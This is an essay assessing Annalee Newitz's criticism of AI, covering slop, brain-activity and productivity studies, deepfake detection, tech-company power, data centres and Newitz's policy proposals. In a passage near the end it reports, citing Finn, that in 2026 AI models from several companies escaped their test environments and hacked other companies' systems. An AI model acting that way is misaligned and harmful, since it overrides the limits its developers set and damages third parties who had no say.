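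Newitz concedes that LLMs are useful. They had heard many accounts of Anthropic's products helping people develop software, and compared the products to a calculator in the nineteenth century, a tool that gets people to a certain point so that they can build on it. They complained that too much money had pushed LLMs into products and services where nobody needs them and where they hinder work.

### The year of slop

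Newitz's best-known attack on what LLMs produce is *This year we were drowning in a sea of slick, nonsensical AI slop*, a New Scientist column of December 10, 2025. Newitz wrote that in 2025 slop "rotted nearly every platform on the internet" and began to rot people's minds too. The column mentions reports of chatbots that encouraged delusions and self-harm, and OpenAI's video app Sora, on which Altman let people make fake videos of him stealing computer chips and singing in a toilet bowl.

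The most original part of the column is about history. Newitz, who writes books on archaeology, worries that future historians will dig down to our time and hit a layer of slop, "slick and full of lies". Newitz thinks slop is in some ways worse than propaganda. People make propaganda for a specific purpose, so historians can learn a lot from it about their politics and problems. It is harder to find a purpose behind slop, and Newitz says it "erases us from our own historical record".

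But people publish slop for reasons too, often money or attention, and a historian who found the video of Altman stealing chips would learn something about 2025. Newitz's remarks to KQED also make the older record look less trustworthy than the column does, since powerful people produced so much of it. The quantity of slop is a better reason to worry. A king had to pay for his inscriptions, whereas anyone can now make thousands of fake documents for almost nothing, and the real ones may be hard to find among them.

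Newitz expects readers to turn to paper. They told KQED that nobody can be sure whether a person wrote something on the internet, but that a scribbled, cut-up zine would obviously be their own work. They have promised that the revived Starlog will appear only in print, with no AI slop. There is some evidence that suspected AI use reduces trust. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that gets AI users to reflect on their habits, a 2023 experiment found that AI made email replies more polished and cheerful, but recipients who suspected its use trusted the sender less.

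### Essays and brain activity

Newitz supports the column's case with figures from three studies. Newitz writes that people who use LLMs to write essays show "far less brain activity" than people who don't. *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), is the source of this claim and reports an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers divided 54 people into three groups of 18 and recorded electrical signals from their scalps. One group wrote essays with an LLM, one with a search engine and one with no tools. After three sessions, 18 participants returned for a fourth, in which the LLM users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used an LLM.

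The LLM group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly the signals at different electrodes are linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. When they switched to writing without help, some of their connectivity remained low.

The column misstates the result, because connectivity is not the same as brain activity. In their comment on the MIT paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) explain that the researchers counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer of these connections did not necessarily have less brain activity. Stanković and colleagues estimate that a reliable test would have needed about 159 people. They also point out that the search engine group quoted their own essays about as well as the people with no tools, which counts against the idea that the mental harm increases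 as people hand over more of the task.

Newitz describes slop as "rotting our minds", but the researchers asked journalists not to use words such as "brain rot", according to Make Tech Easier.

Later evidence gives more support to the worry itself. *PAUSE* also summarises a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could do for them, and they did worse on later questions they had to answer under supervision. This finding is about students who skip practice, and it draws on much more data than the MIT experiment.

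### The 95 per cent

Newitz's claim about the workplace is the least accurate of the three. They write that, according to one study, AI lowers productivity when introduced into the workplace, and that 95 per cent of organisations deploying it report no noticeable return.

The 95 per cent figure comes from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's Project NANDA. They interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They write in their summary that 95 per cent of organisations get "zero return", but the figure is based on AI tools built for a specific task. About 60 per cent of organisations had looked into such tools, 20 per cent had tried one and 5 per cent had succeeded, meaning that users or executives credited the tool with a marked and lasting effect on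 productivity or profit.

Rob Wiblin points out in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that most of the 95 per cent had never tried a custom tool, and that about a quarter of the organisations that had tried one succeeded. He adds that the researchers were developing or selling the kind of technology their report recommends. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticises the report for never showing where the headline number came from. Challapally and colleagues call their figures only "directionally accurate".

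According to the report, tools like ChatGPT mainly make individuals more productive without improving company profits, and workers at over 90 per cent of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. The report did not find that AI lowers productivity. Newitz may have merged it with Harvard Business Review's *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, a September 2025 article that cites the 95 per cent figure and blames low-effort AI work that colleagues have to fix. 404 Media reports that the workslop research used a survey of 1,150 workers, so it measured what people said about their colleagues' work, not how much anyone produced.

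Other surveys are somewhat more favourable to AI. In Wharton's *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), three out of four business leaders reported positive returns, though leaders who approved the spending may judge it generously. A workplace survey by the firm Section, covered by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East in 2026, found that nearly a quarter of respondents saved no time with AI and another 44 per cent saved less than four hours a week. Newitz was right that the gains in ordinary offices fell well short of the advertising, but should not have cited this study as evidence of a loss.

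### The 62 per cent

Newitz also writes that people can recognise AI-generated videos only 62 per cent of the time. Microsoft researchers Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) tested still images, not videos, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*. They used an online game in which players judged 15 pictures as real or AI-generated. About 12,500 people played it in the first week of August 2024 and made roughly 287,000 judgements. They were right 62 per cent of the time overall and 63 per cent of the time on the AI-generated pictures. The mistake makes little difference to Newitz's point, because Roca and colleagues mention earlier studies of deepfake videos with success rates close to 60 per cent.

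The figure was already old when Newitz used it, and Roca and colleagues warned that it probably overstated how well people could tell real images from AI-generated ones by the time their paper came out. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, gave 165 people a harder set of pictures that month, and they averaged 54 per cent, hardly better than guessing. But Newitz goes too far in saying that deepfakes make truth online "impossible to verify". Roca and colleagues were developing a detection program that correctly identified more than 95 per cent of both real and AI-generated images in their own tests.

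One detail of the Microsoft study supports Newitz's fears for history better than the percentage does. The three pictures that players found hardest were all real photographs from the United States national archives. Only 12.6 per cent of judgements were correct for the hardest one, which shows American troops in Afghanistan. People who have learned to expect fakes may also reject genuine historical records.

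### Mathematics, code and control in late 2026

Newitz's claim in the column that chatbots "regurgitate words without meaning" has proved a poor guide to what AI can do. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him that month as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In October OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation. Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction.

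Both proofs exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so their validity doesn't depend on whether they sound plausible to a reader. This rules out the answer usually available to a defender of the parrot comparison, that human readers supply the meaning in what an LLM writes. These systems may do more than complete sentences. If they don't, then completing sentences is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and we can't infer the systems' limits from that description.

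The calculator comparison has held up better, but it understates how much work AI now does. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work. Calculator users also direct and review their work, but they don't usually hand over the whole problem.

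Newitz can still reply that calculators surpassed everyone at arithmetic long ago without becoming conscious, and that a brilliant proof doesn't show that the machine was conscious while producing it. Newitz's forecast about a human-equivalent consciousness is therefore about as strong as it was in 2025, but it isn't an answer to companies that promise only performance. Newitz also told Worthington in 2026 that solving problems "that we can't solve on our own" was among the science fictional hopes. The Riemann hypothesis had seemed to be such a problem, since mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years.

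Newitz's dismissal of the fear that people will lose control of AI has also become harder to defend. Finn recounts that during 2026, AI models from several leading companies escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. These incidents fall far short of an AI turning the planet into paperclips, and Newitz could fairly say that they call for stricter rules on companies rather than stories about gods. But the models went past limits that people had set for them, and they didn't need human-equivalent consciousness to do it. So even if Newitz is right to doubt that anyone will soon build a conscious machine, that doesn't show that people can control the machines they already have.

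## What does Newitz say about the power of technology companies?

Twelve years before "Autonomous" came out, Newitz was criticising companies for making their own laws. In a consumer guide for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Newitz (2005) examined end user license agreements, the long legal texts that people must accept, by clicking "I Agree", before using a program. Customers never negotiate these agreements and rarely read them, yet almost every computer user has accepted the same terms. Newitz concluded that software companies were in effect "changing laws without going through any kind of legislative process".

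Microsoft, for example, barred customers from publishing performance tests of its database software without permission, though it could publish its own. The advertising company Claria made people agree not to remove its pop-up software with unauthorised tools or encourage others to do so. By using iTunes, customers accepted any terms Apple might add later. Many companies also disclaimed responsibility for faulty software, whereas the maker of a microwave is liable if it blows up.

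Newitz recommended lawsuits, new consumer laws and boycotts. Boycotts had already worked at least once. When Yahoo bought the web host GeoCities in 1999, it claimed ownership of everything users had put there, but gave the rights back after users organised against it. The courts were less helpful. According to EFF's *New White Paper Outlines How Click-Through Agreements Erode Privacy, Fundamental Liberties*, the guide came out a day before the game company Blizzard was due to file a brief against three programmers who had built a free game server. EFF was helping to defend the programmers, but the appeals court ruled for Blizzard that September.

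The indenture contracts in "Autonomous" resemble these licences, since people have no real chance to refuse them either.

### From social media to AI

In the 2019 New York Times essay "A Better Internet Is Waiting for Us", Newitz thought the worst result of social media was the loss of an open public sphere, and asked designers, scholars and novelists what might replace it. The designer Erika Hall blamed the business model, because Facebook and Twitter earned money from the attention that outrage attracts. The novelist John Scalzi wanted profiles that block everyone until the user lets them in. Safiya Umoja Noble, who studies bias in algorithms, proposed "slow media", which would limit how fast posts spread so that human moderators could check them.

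Newitz also tested the opposite idea, a public sphere run by algorithms. They asked Janelle Shane, who writes about AI, to give OpenAI's GPT-2, an early LLM, the terms of service of a virtual world. It produced rules about "detachable drones" and a "child virus", and Newitz concluded that media run by algorithms were doomed to fail. That evidence is weaker now, because a 2026 LLM can easily write a sensible code of conduct. But Newitz argued that even a brilliant, unbiased algorithm would not fix social media while people still thought of it as a public square. Newitz thought it was more like millions of karaoke boxes, with the people in each unable to hear those in the others.

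Newitz made a more definite proposal in *The singularity is officially over* (2022), an issue of The Hypothesis published in November, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They argued that nobody should run a public square for profit, and suggested that donations and governments could pay for a social network, as they do for public broadcasters. The issue also quotes a column in which Newitz predicted that AI would make "a small number of pseudo-monarchs very rich" and turn everyone else into their playthings. The novelist Ken MacLeod objected that Newitz had misused the word "technocracy" in the column, and Newitz agreed that "techno-oligarchy" was the better word.

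### The AI boom as a political choice

Newitz has lived through several booms in San Francisco and thinks all of them begin the same way. They told KQED in 2026 that industrialists with little interest in the public good pour money into a city full of radicals and outcasts, and "something fricking weird happens". They think the politics have changed, however. They remember the dot-com boom of the late 1990s as excessive but joyful. They find the AI boom nihilistic, and connect it with the investor Peter Thiel, calls for a return to monarchy, and the "network state", the idea that online communities should found their own countries. A year earlier, they had told Lamar that right-wingers had captured the city's utopian ideas about the future.

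Madrigal, who interviewed Newitz, suggested another reason for the gloom. He said that most people in the 1990s thought the world was getting better, but that by 2026 people across the political spectrum no longer did. If he is right, some of the darkness Newitz sees in the AI industry is a pessimism shared by the whole country.

Newitz told KQED that they thought investors had put $200 billion into AI in San Francisco over six years. The figure is plausible, and probably low if it means money raised by companies based there. OpenAI announced funding rounds of $40 billion in March 2025 and $110 billion in February 2026, and Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 and $30 billion the following February. These four rounds alone total $193 billion. But the companies spend much of this money on chips and data centres outside the city.

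Newitz calls this investment a political choice and asks what even part of the money could have done for public transit or a smart grid, an electricity network that uses software to match supply and demand. They add that a smart grid is AI too, so they aren't objecting to AI as such. Newitz complains that nobody voted on this investment, but that also means the $200 billion isn't in a public budget, where a city could move it to its buses. Governments would have to raise the money through taxes.

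### Data centres as bodies

Newitz told KQED that data centres are AI's bodies, and that companies usually put them in a "have not" state or region, where other people live with the environmental effects. Newitz called this arrangement colonial. They had made a similar point around 2023 on EFF's podcast "How to Fix the Internet", when Cindy Cohn, then EFF's executive director, suggested that free copying might offer a glimpse of a world without scarcity. Newitz replied that Amazon's web services don't exist in heaven. They depend on machines that eventually become waste, and on people who look after the servers.

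Sloan, Madrigal's co-host, objected that it makes no difference to an LLM which building it runs in, because the landscape it moves through is language. Newitz told him to stop denying that an LLM has a body. Sloan's description may help explain what an LLM can do, but it doesn't help people who live next to the building where one runs.

Newitz's claim about poor regions is only partly right. The world's largest cluster of data centres is in northern Virginia, much of it in Loudoun County, one of the richest counties in the United States. But Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data centre in Memphis with gas turbines near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had polluted air. Companies look for power, land and fast permits, which they sometimes find in rich places.

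Because a data centre has a physical location, residents can also go to a planning meeting and oppose it, whereas they can't vote on how a company trains an LLM. In Kane's 2026 Scientific American article *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore suggests that the fight over data centres may be where the machine stops.

### How an app can ruin a restaurant

In "Automatic Noodle", a company can have power over people without owning them. The robots' restaurant starts out as a ghost kitchen, which sells only through delivery. People find it by searching an app called Grando Sando, Newitz's version of Grubhub. If the restaurant doesn't appear when someone searches for noodles, Newitz told Gazetteer SF, "that's death".

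This makes the restaurant easy to attack. When people who hate robots post false reviews, the restaurant falls in the app's ranking and loses orders. Grando Sando's owners don't have to dislike robots for this to happen, because their system counts ratings without checking whether the reviewers have eaten there.

Newitz based this on real cases. The restaurant critic Esther Tseng told them that restaurant owners worry a lot about such attacks, and Newitz has seen people flood the book site Goodreads with bad ratings for queer authors before even advance copies exist. Newitz told Lamar that this resembles real bombing because it is indiscriminate, though less violent. But the people who attack the noodle restaurant choose their target carefully. An organised boycott might be a closer comparison, although a false reviewer, unlike a boycotter, doesn't give up anything they would otherwise have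 bought and can post again under another name.

Some of the regulation in the book is good. In KQED's *Exploited Robots and a Commitment to Community Populate 2060's San Francisco*, Newitz explains that the kitchen's former owners fled to the United States because they were involved in a cryptocurrency scam, which is still legal there. California's consumer protection laws drove out the swindlers, but the laws don't help the robots with the app. A restaurant that depends on a platform isn't its employee or quite its customer, and would need a right to challenge its ranking and have false reviews removed.

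### Can a machine find out what people want?

Madrigal told Newitz that many people in San Francisco now hope to learn what humans are by feeding everything humans have made into a machine. Newitz sees this as a symptom of growing authoritarianism, because it lets one central system decide what people need. They called it "a way of avoiding democracy". Newitz wants trans people to be free and public transit to work, and said people have to make such demands at the voting booth and in the streets.

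This argument is stronger than the one Newitz drew from GPT-2 in 2019, because it doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes. Even a perfect prediction of how someone would vote isn't a vote, because the person has not had a chance to listen to anyone, change their mind or refuse.

But AI can also help people talk to each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with more than 5,000 participants in the United Kingdom. In small groups, each member wrote down an opinion on divisive political questions. An LLM drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. Members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time,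 and the groups were less divided afterwards.

This system addresses part of Newitz's objection, because it starts from what people have written about the question they are discussing, and they can reject the result. But it still filters their words through a company's model, which Newitz fears will distort them, and no government had to act on what the groups agreed. A city that used such a system would need to publish the original opinions alongside the summary, so that people could check whether the summary had left any out.

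### Do AI companies share one politics?

Newitz's description of the boom as reactionary and anti-democratic fits Thiel better than the industry as a whole. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group that planned to spend over $100 million on elections and to oppose candidates who wanted strict AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026, however, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

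The companies have also disagreed about particular laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation later that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in The New York Times. In September, Anthropic endorsed a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans.

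Some AI companies want regulation that others are paying to prevent, but this disagreement doesn't resolve Newitz's worry about power. The companies on both sides have far more money to spend on elections than a union or a group of neighbours does, and voters may have to choose between candidates backed by rival AI companies. Even if Anthropic sincerely wants the safeguards it spends money to promote, it may still have too much influence over what they are.

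### What Newitz wants

Newitz has never published a single programme for AI, but the interviews contain most of one:

- They told Worthington that AI rules should protect workers and consumers, and should limit how LLMs use surveillance data, copyrighted work, medical records and data held by the state.
- They told Gazetteer SF that writers should sue and boycott AI companies, and that new regulations should stop the companies from "harvesting our work".
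- They told KQED that some of the money going into AI should pay for public transit, smart grids and university research on how AI affects people.
- They also want the humanities and social sciences to play a larger part in developing LLMs, since companies that say they are building people ought to consult those who study them.

Companies already consult some of these people. For example, Amanda Askell, a philosopher, leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character. But a philosopher who works for a company can't publish whatever she likes about its products, so Newitz's idea of paying universities to do the research would still be useful.

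Newitz told Gazetteer SF that the conversation about writers' work is "easy", but the law has turned out to be harder. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train its models on books it had bought, but that the company had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated books, but the lawsuit did not give writers the power to refuse to have their books used for training.

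This is also in tension with Newitz's older views. In 2005 they defended fair use against software companies, and the hero of "Autonomous" copies patented drugs. On the EFF podcast they compared corporations that hoard stories and media to colonisers, and mentioned piracy as a way around them. AI companies now rely on fair use too. Newitz could answer that a programmer who takes apart a game differs from a company that copies millions of books to build a commercial product. The distinction is reasonable, but stronger copyright law would probably protect those corporations as well as writers. Rules that apply only to AI training would fit Newitz's principles better.

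### Creative work and Starlog

Newitz took up the threat to creative work in a New Scientist column of August 5, 2023, when Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike, partly over AI. The Markup's *The Writers’ Strike Over AI Is Bigger Than Hollywood* (2023) shows a protester at a Times Square rally that July with a sign reading "AI is Soulless". Two weeks after the column, New Scientist printed letters from readers, including Mckeown, Keyne and colleagues (2023). In the editor's pick, a reader assured Newitz that no machine could replace them, because their personality came through in every column. The letters page also included some praise for AI's ability to write a "legally perfect letter" to the council for anyone with a problem.

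Readers may stay loyal to a columnist they know by name, but few people know who wrote the product descriptions and subtitles they read, so those writers are easier to replace.

As editor of Starlog, Newitz can keep AI slop out of at least one magazine. They have revived it in print only, and Liptak reports in *Legendary magazine Starlog is being resurrected* that it will come out once a year. The first issue, Starlog's *The Magazine, Vol. 2 #1* (2026), has 100 pages and original cover art by Gabriel Yeganyan. Madrigal pointed out that people can print words an AI has written, so readers will still have to trust the editor, who has time to know the contributors when publishing only 100 pages a year.

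### Harms outside work

Newitz wants AI rules to center on workers because, they told Worthington, people always discuss AI in the context of a workplace. Several of Newitz's examples don't fit this reasoning. The robots who run the noodle restaurant work for themselves, and an employment law would not restore their ranking. The chatbots in the 2025 column on slop, which encouraged delusions and self-harm, hurt people who were using them at home.

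The consumer protections Newitz also wants could cover the chatbots, but some of the people AI harms are not customers. A family living near gas turbines in Memphis may never have used xAI's products, and needs laws on pollution and planning instead. The companies hacked by escaped AI models in 2026 had not necessarily bought anything from the developers either. A rule about how developers test and contain their models would have protected them.
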